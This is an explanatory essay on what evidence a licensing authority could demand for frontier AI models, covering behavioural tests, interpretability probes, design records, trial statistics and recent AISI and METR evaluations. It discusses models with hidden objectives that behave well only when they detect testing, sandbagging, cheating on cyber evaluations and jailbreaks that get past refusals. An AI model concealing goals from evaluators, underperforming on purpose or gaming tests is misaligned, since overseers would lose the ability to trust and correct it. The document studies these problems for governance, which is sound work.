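# Evidence for licensing frontier AI models: behavioural tests, interpretability and design analysis

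## What a licence would decide and what can be offered as evidence

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Under a licensing regime for such models, a developer could not train or release one until a public authority had examined evidence about its safety and given permission. Legislators, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed such regimes, often modelled on the approval of medicines or aircraft. Much of the public argument is about whether the state should have this power at all. Every version of the idea also raises the narrower question of what evidence the developer should have to submit. It could submit test results, an analysis of the model's internal computations, or records of how it built the model, and each supports different conclusions.

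### What makes a rule a licence

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this sort of licensing approval regulation and build it from two powers. The regulator can require a firm to run tests before a further step, such as putting a product on the market, and can forbid that step based on the results. They base this on the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides on a new drug using trial results and manufacturing data that the company submits. The two powers depend on each other. A regulator probably wants more assurance before a launch than the firm would want for itself, so the veto gives the firm most of its reason to test more than it otherwise would and to use the regulator's methods.

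Several rules resemble licences but include no veto over a model's release. Transparency rules require developers to disclose what they do about safety. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to *United States* (2026), a survey of the new American rules by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. Illinois will require annual outside audits from 2028, but auditors will check whether the developer has complied with the law, not decide whether its next model may be released. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that the state transparency laws, which Anthropic had supported, are no longer enough and that frontier models should undergo technical testing, as aircraft do.

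Even compulsory testing before release can fall short of a licence. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposed American framework that would require CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

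Under liability, a court makes the developer pay after someone has been harmed, and the prospect of paying should make the developer careful. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026), an opinion article on Common Dreams, makes the usual objection that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on money being able to make good the harm afterwards, which it could not do for a catastrophe on the largest scale. This is a reason to add a licence, but hardly a reason to abolish liability. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval regulation exists alongside other forms of regulation in many fields.

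As of December 2026, no US statute requires a licence for a frontier model. An executive order in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provided for voluntary pre-release reviews and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. The think tank Center for American Progress nevertheless considers the outcome a licence in practice in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Congress has several bills before it but no consensus on what could pass, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In China, the registration of AI products already gives the government a veto, according to the James Madison Institute.

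### When a developer would need one

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the making of a frontier model into three stages at which the law could require a licence: assembling the hardware, training, and deployment. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model there and another once the model was ready for customers. A regime could instead require a single licence at deployment and make it conditional on how the developer had trained the model. But some of the danger comes before deployment. For example, a rival state can steal a model from an insecure computing cluster.

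Smith's scheme leaves out internal use, which is now important because developers use new models for their own coding and research. Amodei's later proposals, as reported in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026), would let regulators block a training run or internal use as well as a release.

A drug is the same molecule after approval as before, but a licensed model can be altered or put to a different use. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers have almost entirely undone the safety measures in some language models by fine-tuning them (training them a little further) on a small number of harmful examples. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) stresses that even an unaltered model can behave very differently from one application to another.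 An authority that had licensed a model as a chat assistant would still have to decide whether the developer needs fresh permission to let customers fine-tune it, or to publish its weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model computes).

### Who must prove what, and how firmly

Whenever the decision is made, the law has to specify who bears the burden of proof, that is, who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. Under a licence, the developer loses. Smith, for instance, would allow deployment only if the developer demonstrated that the model would behave safely.

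The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would put the burden of proof on the government when it uses its emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Suppose a model passes every test, but assessors see patterns in its internal computations that they cannot explain. A licensing authority could refuse permission until somebody explains them, but the Secretary could hardly suspend the model on that ground, because an unexplained pattern falls far short of showing an imminent catastrophic risk.

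The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. A law could require the developer to show that the model is more likely safe than not, or that the chance of a catastrophe is below a stated figure. A low standard lets dangerous models through, while one that no existing method can meet amounts to a ban, even if legislators didn't intend one. Legislators therefore need to know what the available evidence can show to choose a standard sensibly.

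Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong with a drug, such as liver damage, and have established statistics for how often it happens. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that AI regulators would have this advantage. The possible harms of frontier AI are deeply uncertain, and their frequency even more so. It also matters whether the authority publishes its standard, because a developer subject only to official discretion cannot know in advance what it has to prove. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) contrasts such discretion with a governance process, which has published thresholds and fixed timelines.

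### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model and tells the authority that it will not help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack and that it has no hidden objective, meaning a goal it pursues but does not reveal in its ordinary outputs. What evidence could the developer offer for each claim?

An applicant could submit behavioural evidence, which comes from giving the model inputs or tasks and judging only what it outputs or does. Testers would ask the model for working attack code, let it operate freely in a simulated company network, and try to bypass its refusals. To look for a hidden objective, they would create situations where the model could advance one and watch what it did. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query the model as the minimum an informative audit needs, because the answers are concrete evidence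 about the system being audited. Tlaie and Farrell are more critical and argue that most outside evaluation of this type amounts to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe".

Interpretability evidence comes from a model's internal computations. As a model processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how these computations produce the model's behaviour. A common and fairly modest tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as deception, from the activations. The developer in the example might report that a probe for deception detected none while the model answered questions about its goals.

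Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, a model's habit of pandering to its users, to show what such evidence could add. An assessor who worries that a model gives conservatives and liberals different answers can collect conversations in which it seems not to. It would be better evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal state which kind of user it was talking to, since a model cannot adjust its answers to something it does not represent. But a classifier may fail either because the information is missing or because the classifier is too simple to find it, and Casper and colleagues describe the methods as imperfect.

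Design evidence covers the model's architecture, training data, training objectives and development process. The developer might show that it removed attack code from the training data, or share its records of which behaviour the training rewarded, so that an assessor could look for anything that might have taught the model an unwanted goal. Such records can reveal shortcuts that no test would. But they describe only what the developer did, and a developer who follows a careful plan can still produce a model that behaves in ways the developer did not foresee. For a licence to train, design evidence is nearly all the authority has, because there is no model yet to test or examine internally. The authority can assess only the plans, the security of the site and whatever the developer learned from earlier models.

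### What the assessor is allowed to see

An outside assessor can gather only the evidence that the developer's grant of access permits. Casper and colleagues distinguish the following forms.

| Access | What the assessor gets | What this makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for inputs of the assessor's choosing | Test sets, attacks by hand or by automated search |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words or some of the activations | Attacks that use this information |
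| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model indirectly, without copying its weights | Attacks that use gradients, mechanistic interpretability, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and gradients | The same techniques, with the weights in the assessor's hands |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, details of deployment, the developer's own test results | Review of the data and methods, better-aimed tests |

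The gradients in the table measure how the model's output would change with a small change to its input or weights. An attacker can use them to work out which changes would move the output in the desired direction. The reasoning that many current models write out before they answer counts as grey-box information when the developer hides it from ordinary users.

Outside-the-box access is separate from white-box access, not a further step beyond it. An assessor who has all of a model's weights still cannot tell from them what data the developer used, and one who has the developer's complete files but no access to the model cannot question it. The form of access also does not determine the kind of evidence. An assessor who fine-tunes a model to find out whether it will then write attack code needs access to the weights, directly or through an interface, but the evidence is behavioural because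 the assessor judges the model by its output.

Developers have reason to resist handing over weights, which are valuable and could be misused by a thief. De facto white-box access addresses this worry by keeping the weights on the developer's servers while the assessor works through an interface. Casper and colleagues add that nobody has yet settled how to build an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit.

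### Four claims an applicant might have to prove

The value of each kind of evidence depends on the claim it is meant to support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes a related distinction between risks. He writes that the risk of people misusing a model for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them, while the risk of humans losing control of a model depends on careful training, how well the developer can look inside the model, and a willingness to hold it back.

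The easiest claim to prove is that a model has a capability. For example, an applicant might need to show that its model can recognise a request for attack code because its safety plan relies on that ability. Behavioural tests suit this kind of claim well, because performing a task under fair conditions shows that the model can do it, although more trials are needed to establish how reliably.

Showing that a capability is absent is much harder. If a model fails at a thousand attacks, it may lack the skill, or the testers may not have found the prompt or tools that would have brought it out. Casper and colleagues argue that, without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system that the assessor sees only from outside, though queries can still reveal failures. Evidence of absence might come from a thorough understanding of the model's computations,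 or from proof that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the skill, but either would be hard to establish for a large model.

The developer's statement that its model "will not help" with a cyberattack can mean either that the model lacks the skill or that safeguards hold. In the second case the model has the skill, but its training to refuse, the filters on its inputs and outputs, or the monitoring of its users keep people from getting at it. Frontier developers may often have to make this second claim now. The Center for American Progress traces the American reviews of 2026 to Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had formidable hacking abilities, and a developer with a model of that class cannot plausibly claim that it lacks the skill. Whether safeguards hold also depends on who is trying to defeat them. A single successful attack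 refutes the claim that they always hold, and a record of failed attacks supports it only to the extent that the attackers were good. Casper and colleagues value attacks that use the model's internals, even for a product whose customers will never see those internals, because such attacks are stronger and surviving them is better evidence.

The last claim is that the model has no hidden objective. This is also a claim of absence, but it is harder to test because a hidden objective may affect how the model behaves during the test. A model that lacks the skill to break into a network will fail whether or not anyone is watching, but a model with a hidden goal could answer every question as a harmless model would for as long as it believed it was being tested. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such goal, unless the testers have some reason to think that the model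 could not tell, or did not care, that they were testing it. The developer would have to find that reason, or look for evidence in the model's internal computations or training history.

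## What passing a test can prove

Suppose first that a model hides nothing and gives dangerous help at some fixed rate. If testers run a number of trials and see no failures, the rate may still be above zero, because a short run can easily miss a rare failure. Elementary statistics gives an upper limit on that rate.

### Counting clean trials

Call the failure rate p and the number of trials n. If the trials are independent, the chance that every one of them is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance shrinks as p grows, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which it has fallen to 5%:

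(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so np is about 3 and the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to use this rule when reporting a series of operations without a complication. After 100 such operations, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate much above 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

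To bring the bound down to one in a million, testers need 3/n to equal 1/1,000,000, which takes about three million trials without a failure. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and they need 4.6 million. A model that fails once in a million requests would still fail a hundred times a day if it answered a hundred million requests a day.

The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would get through all n trials less than one time in twenty, not that this particular model has a 95% chance of being below the bound. To estimate that chance, an assessor must also state how likely the various failure rates seemed before the test, which statisticians call a prior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback recommend putting everything one knows into the prior. They warn that priors meant to express ignorance can give conflicting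 answers, and that a deliberately cautious prior can backfire when somebody uses the result in a later decision.

The prior matters most when the test is short compared with the claim. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines claims such as the standard often quoted for airliners, less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. It shows that an observer who starts from ignorance and watches a program run for some number of hours without failing should expect an even chance that it will last as long again. The observer must therefore watch a billion hours without a failure to expect an even chance of a billion more. In another example, the requirement is a million hours and the testers can run the program for only a thousand. They can then accept the program only if they more or less believed, before testing began,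 that it would meet the requirement.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, express the same difficulty in years. A flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for an average of about ten billion hours before failing. Testing a single copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take about 114 years.

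Language models avoid part of this problem. Butler and Finelli found that testing becomes feasible for a system that rarely receives inputs in service but that testers can run quickly. If the system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years fall to 16 days. Short questions to a language model are also quick to test, and a frontier developer could probably run three million of them. But if an agent works for a day on each trial, three million trials take more than 8,000 machine-years.

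*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so more now depends on whether the testing software is trustworthy, particularly the oracle, the part that decides whether an output counts as a failure. No human team will read three million answers from a language model, so the oracle will usually be another model. If it detects only half of the failures, the true bound doubles to 6/n, and we can't calculate the bound at all without knowing what fraction it detects.

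A developer whose model fails a trial will normally retrain it and test again. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials then goes back to zero, because the repair may have introduced a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence in a repair except another long run without failures. Later repairs also improve reliability less. In one military control system they analysed, the common faults appeared early, and total testing time then grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

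### What the trials have to resemble

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they are representative, meaning that they come from the same mix of inputs the model will receive in use. Testers can do much to make trials independent, for instance by sampling prompts at random and not counting twenty rewordings of one request as twenty trials. For a general-purpose model, the assumption of representativeness is much less likely to hold.

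Test results were already a shaky basis for predicting how reliable ordinary software would be outside the test environment. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. But the engineers of a flight controller know what its inputs will be, whereas a general-purpose model accepts any text, along with documents, tools and instructions that its developer has never seen, and people find new uses for it after release.

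Some users choose inputs because they produce failures. Suppose one phrasing in a hundred thousand gets past a model's refusals. Random testing will probably miss it, but once somebody finds it and posts it online, it will make up a larger share of dangerous requests. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor changes in form moved leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20%.

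Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, works out what a mismatch between testing and use can cost. Imagine a model that behaves safely except when some trigger is present. The trigger need not be sinister: Srivastava's examples include a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all winter. Let ε be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, δ the share of real inputs that do, and L the amount of extra harm when it is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random tests, any method of estimating the risk in use will, for either the triggered model or a safe one, be wrong on average by at least

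δL(1 − ε)ᵐ / 4

If a trigger appears in one test input in 10,000 but in half of all real inputs, and the harm is the greatest possible, Srivastava's bound after a thousand tests is about 0.11. The assessor's estimate of the risk would then be off by at least 11 percentage points, whatever statistical method is used. More tests help, but slowly. For a trigger present in one test input in a thousand, 2,996 random tests give a 95% chance of meeting it at least once (the rule of three in reverse). The bound concerns models built to be as hard to test as possible and does not imply that ordinary training produces them, but it does show that a clean record gives no general guarantee when the trigger is rare in the tests and common in use.

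Training data can also make a test unreliable, because a model may have seen the questions, or similar ones, online. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) proves that an evaluator who has only the model's answers to a test set it may have trained on can trust the results only if real inputs concentrate on fairly few cases. Otherwise, the model could have memorised the answers and be wrong about nearly everything else. A transit agency's chatbot meets the condition reasonably well, since many passengers will ask the price of a monthly pass and it hardly matters whether the chatbot memorised the answer. Some everyday use of general chatbots may be similar. Talwar cites a study in which 66 tasks covered more than 30% of real ChatGPT prompts. But requests for help with a new kind of cyberattack are rare and varied, and a model could learn to refuse every request on a published list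 without refusing new ones. An authority that wanted to rely on a test of these refusals would need fresh questions each time.

Levy and Perl think statistical tests can nevertheless support a certificate. They propose that a state authority publicly set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer would then sample variations of known inputs within that range and calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, without access to the model's internals. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, for which the range would cover glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise. They control sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality, which would require more than two billion billion samples to show, with 99% confidence, that a system meets an aviation-standard failure rate of one in a billion.

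This seems a sensible way to license a braking system with a less extreme target. It suits a frontier model less well, because Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and any input outside the declared range. An authority could use their method to certify a model for a narrow job, such as sorting insurance claims, but not for general release, where strangers could ask it for anything.

### When two models leave the same record

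The failures considered so far don't depend on whether the model is being tested, but failures caused by a hidden objective may. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model which conceals a property during evaluation produces the same record of behaviour as a model which never had it. Adding trials doesn't help, because the concealing model passes those too. Three million clean trials would show that a model rarely misbehaves in tests, which is true of both models.

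The argument applies in full only if the model can tell when it is being tested, as some current models sometimes can, and never reveals its hidden objective by mistake. A real model might slip occasionally, in which case passing is some evidence that it has no hidden objective. Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. It multiplies the prior odds that the model has a hidden objective by the probability that a model with one would pass, divided by the probability that a model without one would pass.

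In a hypothetical example, an assessor starts with a 5% probability that a new model has a hidden objective, or odds of 1 to 19. A model with such an objective passes the behavioural test 90% of the time, and a model without one passes 99% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which lowers the probability from 5% to 4.6%. The developer can truthfully report that the model passed, but the assessor has almost as much reason to worry as before.

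Suppose the assessor also runs a linear probe for deception on the model's activations. The probe raises an alarm for 95% of models that have a hidden objective and for 1% of clean ones, and its errors are independent of the behavioural test's. If the probe raises no alarm, the odds of a hidden objective are multiplied by a further 0.05/0.99, and the probability drops to 0.24%. This large improvement depends on the 95% detection rate, which researchers can measure only on kinds of deception they have examples of. If this model's deception is of an unfamiliar kind that the probe catches only 20% of the time, the probability drops only to 3.7%.

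| Evidence so far | Models with a hidden objective | Clean models | Chance of a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Passed the behavioural test | 450 | 9,405 | 4.6% |
| Passed, and the 95% probe stayed silent | about 23 | about 9,311 | 0.24% |
| Passed, and the 20% probe stayed silent | 360 | about 9,311 | 3.7% |

The assessor sees the same result in both of the bottom two rows, a probe that raised no alarm. Evidence from a model's internals is therefore only as reliable as its validated sensitivity, meaning the sensitivity measured on cases like the one at hand. An assessor who thinks the sensitivity is equally likely to be 95% or 20% is left with 2.0%. Srivastava rates a probe by its sensitivity plus its specificity (the share of clean cases that raise no alarm) minus one, so a probe no better than guessing scores zero. The score of the probe in the illustration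 falls from 0.94 to 0.19 on the unfamiliar deception.

Bayes' rule gives no extra weight to evidence for being internal. A behavioural test that caught 95% of hidden objectives, with the same false alarm rate as the good probe, would be equally strong evidence. The weak test would need 33 independent passes to bring the probability of a hidden objective down to about where the good probe brings it, and repeated passes would hardly be independent. A model that recognised one test and behaved well would probably recognise the next, so after a few repetitions a further pass would add very little.

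The assumption that the probe is independent of the test is equally doubtful. The models that conceal best in conversation may also be the ones whose deception looks least like the probe's training examples. If so, a deceptive model that passes the test is also more likely to evade the probe, and the 0.24% is too low.

It is also unclear where the 5% should come from. A developer might cite a clean history. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this case. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past projects, and the observer began in ignorance, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 95% takes 18 successes in a row. But counting those successes requires establishing that all 18 earlier models were free of hidden objectives, which the assessor does not know how to do for the nineteenth. The formula also treats the projects as alike, and a new frontier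 model usually differs from its predecessors in size or training.

### Finding a capability and excluding one

A single success shows that a model can write working attack code, but no number of failures proves that it cannot. The rule of three can be used to estimate how high the success rate might still be. If testers try 3,000 approaches chosen at random and none works, up to about one approach in a thousand may still work. If users then make a million similar attempts, a thousand of them could succeed.

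The probe in the illustration has the same asymmetry. If the 95% probe had raised an alarm after the model passed its behavioural test, the chance of a hidden objective would have risen to 82%. Even with the 20% probe, it would have risen to 49%. As long as clean models rarely trigger an alarm, an alarm is strong evidence, and poor sensitivity doesn't weaken it much, though it does make the absence of an alarm nearly worthless as evidence. An authority could therefore reasonably refuse a licence, or at least order an investigation, when a probe raises an alarm, even if it would never grant a licence because the same probe raised none.

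Seth and Sankarapu hold that behavioural tests suffice to show that a capability is present, but not that deception or a hidden objective is absent. They are less clear about limits on capability, accepting behavioural evidence for narrow limits but rejecting it for what they call "bounded catastrophic capability". Their main argument doesn't obviously support this rejection, since a model without the capability has nothing to conceal and one with it usually has no reason to conceal it. The argument does apply if the model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Otherwise, the difficulty is the ordinary one of searching hard enough for the capability.

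Testers can also search harder through elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability with better prompts, tools or further training. If a skilled team with access to the weights spends months trying to get attack code out of a model and fails, an amateur using a chat interface is unlikely to succeed. The developer only needs to prove that the testers were better placed than the people the authority is worried about, not that no prompt would work. This reasoning is weaker if thieves or the public may obtain the model's weights, because some of them may be as skilled as the testers and will have more time.

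A safety margin also helps. The authority could set its limit well below the dangerous skill and refuse to license any model that can do something considerably easier, such as breaking into a poorly defended practice network. Engineers similarly build bridges to carry more than the heaviest expected load. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that software allows this, because such margins need a measurable stress and a system that responds to it smoothly, and software normally offers neither. Hacking skill may be a partial exception, because tasks can be roughly ranked by difficulty and a model that fails at all the simple break-ins will probably fail at the complicated ones. However, models have uneven abilities, and better tools may raise those abilities enough after release to remove the margin.

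An argument built from such pieces can still fall short of the confidence it needs. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, for the claim that a model lacks the ability to add unacceptable cyber risk. That part has seven components, all of which must hold. Confidence of 95% in the whole requires about 99.3% in each component, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% in each, confidence in the whole would be only about 70%. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach where a component depends on a judgement about the future. They add that the figures assume the components are independent, and that several different arguments for the same claim might do better. A developer could also make a weaker claim, for example that the chance of damage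 above a stated sum is below a stated percentage, and defend it with more confidence.

The most promising way to improve tests for hidden objectives is to make them so realistic that the model can't tell them from ordinary use. In the illustration, only 10% of models with a hidden objective failed the behavioural test. If more realistic tests caught 60%, a model that passed would have a 2.1% probability of having a hidden objective, and if they caught 90%, the probability would be 0.5%. But to rely on the 0.5% figure, testers would have to know that their tests catch 90%. Like the designers of the probe, they can measure this only on models that they already know to have hidden objectives, mostly ones that researchers have trained to have them.

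Seth and Sankarapu agree that closer access has improved elicitation, and say they would revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model. Until then, they reject the comparison with aircraft and medical devices, partly because physics or chemistry limits the conditions in which people use those. It is also unclear what a safety margin against a hidden objective would be, since a model could have a large one without first showing a small one. Safety also limits how realistic a test can be. The most convincing way to learn what an agent would do with real power is to give it some, but nobody could safely do that with a sufficiently capable agent.

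## Behavioural tests of frontier models before release

Before releasing a frontier model, developers and outside evaluators test what harm it is capable of, how well its safeguards withstand attack, and what it tends to do when its instructions conflict with another goal. Capability tests are the most developed, and models have begun to pass even the hardest ones.

### Dangerous capabilities

In a dangerous-capability test, evaluators ask a model to do something that would be harmful outside the laboratory and check whether it succeeds. To find out the most it can do, they usually turn off its safeguards, give it tools such as a command line, and let it work for hours. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, tests hacking ability with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack without human help. In earlier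 ranges, AISI planted a chain of weaknesses leading to the target. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security and no planted route, so the models had to find their own.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), it has separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI tested three OpenAI models on it. Each model's only objective was to gain administrator control of the Windows machines in the research section, and AISI gave it no passwords or advice on how to proceed.

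| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate. A model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have had under a 5% chance of that result. AISI also reported that both Astra models did original security research, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It said the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools.

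AISI misconfigured the range, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in, although they still had no login credentials. The test therefore began roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a first foothold, and it can't show that either model would have got in from outside. The test is still useful because attackers can often get a foothold another way, such as with a stolen password. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

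The range was also easier to attack than a well-defended company's network because no security staff watched it or responded to the intrusion, and one of Windows' own defences was off, though automated protection was running. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that the simulated network may even be more secure than many real ones.

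The result bears directly on OpenAI's safety framework. A model reaches Critical, the framework's highest level for cybersecurity, if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a hardened target, given only a broad goal. It also qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical and that AISI considers its result support for that rating. The support seems strong apart from the head start.

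GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret, because AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more computing power or different prompts. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on easier ranges in April 2026, it allowed 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving at that limit. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so a cap of 50 million would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. If a licensing rule did not fix the token budget for such a test, a developer could make a model look less dangerous by stopping the runs early.

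A model can also pass a test by cheating, without showing the skill that the test was meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to examine how the model reached its answer. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, did so before OpenAI released GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not sandbagging. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" gave METR more confidence that its measurements weren't misleading. Although this was a behavioural assessment, it relied partly on the model's reasoning text and on information that only OpenAI had.

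### Models that outgrow the tests

A developer can argue, with a safety margin, that a model is unable to do serious harm only if the model fails a test that is easier than doing that harm. AISI published a template for such inability arguments in cybersecurity in November 2024. Two years later, suitable tests are becoming hard to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building a test called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it.

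METR has the same trouble with tests of autonomous work on software and AI research. It times skilled people on many tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

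Once a model solves nearly every task in a set, the results give almost no upper bound on what it can do. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, discusses METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which had a plausible range of 5 to 66 hours. An authority that had set a limit of 40 hours could not have told from this estimate whether the model exceeded it.

The human times are uncertain as well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's results and found that the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the normal difference between one person and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, the true figure for a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from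 about 12 to 62 hours. This is awkward for licensing because an authority has to judge one particular model, whereas a forecaster can work with the trend.

Evaluators can write longer tasks, but timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours requires 3,200 hours of skilled work, and even then the set may not remain useful for long.

Testers can also set tasks that call for judgement, where models still fall short. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But such failures support an inability argument only if causing the harm requires the same kind of judgement. The Astra models got through Zero Energy even though no one had shown that they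 could design a good evaluation.

Some hacking tests still include many challenges that frontier models fail. The security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI to evaluate GPT-6 Astra, used a set of 226 challenges on real systems, grouped by predicted difficulty. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of them (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). The 140 challenges that GPT-6 Astra didn't solve could support a narrow claim about what it cannot do, provided that the testers tried hard enough. Given the increase from one model to the next, though, later models can't be counted on to keep failing these challenges.

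After preliminary evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level, but did not say that it had. For an applicant with the burden of proof, failing to rule out a capability would have much the same effect as finding it. The developer could no longer use an inability argument and would have to rely on its safeguards instead.

### Attacks on safeguards

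Evaluators test a model's safeguards by trying to get it to comply with requests it should refuse. Some write these attacks, known as jailbreaks, by hand, and others use a second model to generate and refine them automatically. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The share of requests that got through thus fell from 41% to 8.5% between models. It is unclear what 8.5% means for safety, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, eight attempts would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, so an attacker would probably need more. The figure also covers only the model's own refusals. OpenAI also monitors use and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high risk, so it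 might notice a persistent attacker before they succeed.

How useful a refusal rate is as evidence also depends on which attacks the testers used. OpenAI checked GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and then ran new automated attacks. Resistance to the old jailbreaks shows that earlier fixes still work, but only the new attacks provide evidence about methods that outsiders have yet to discover.

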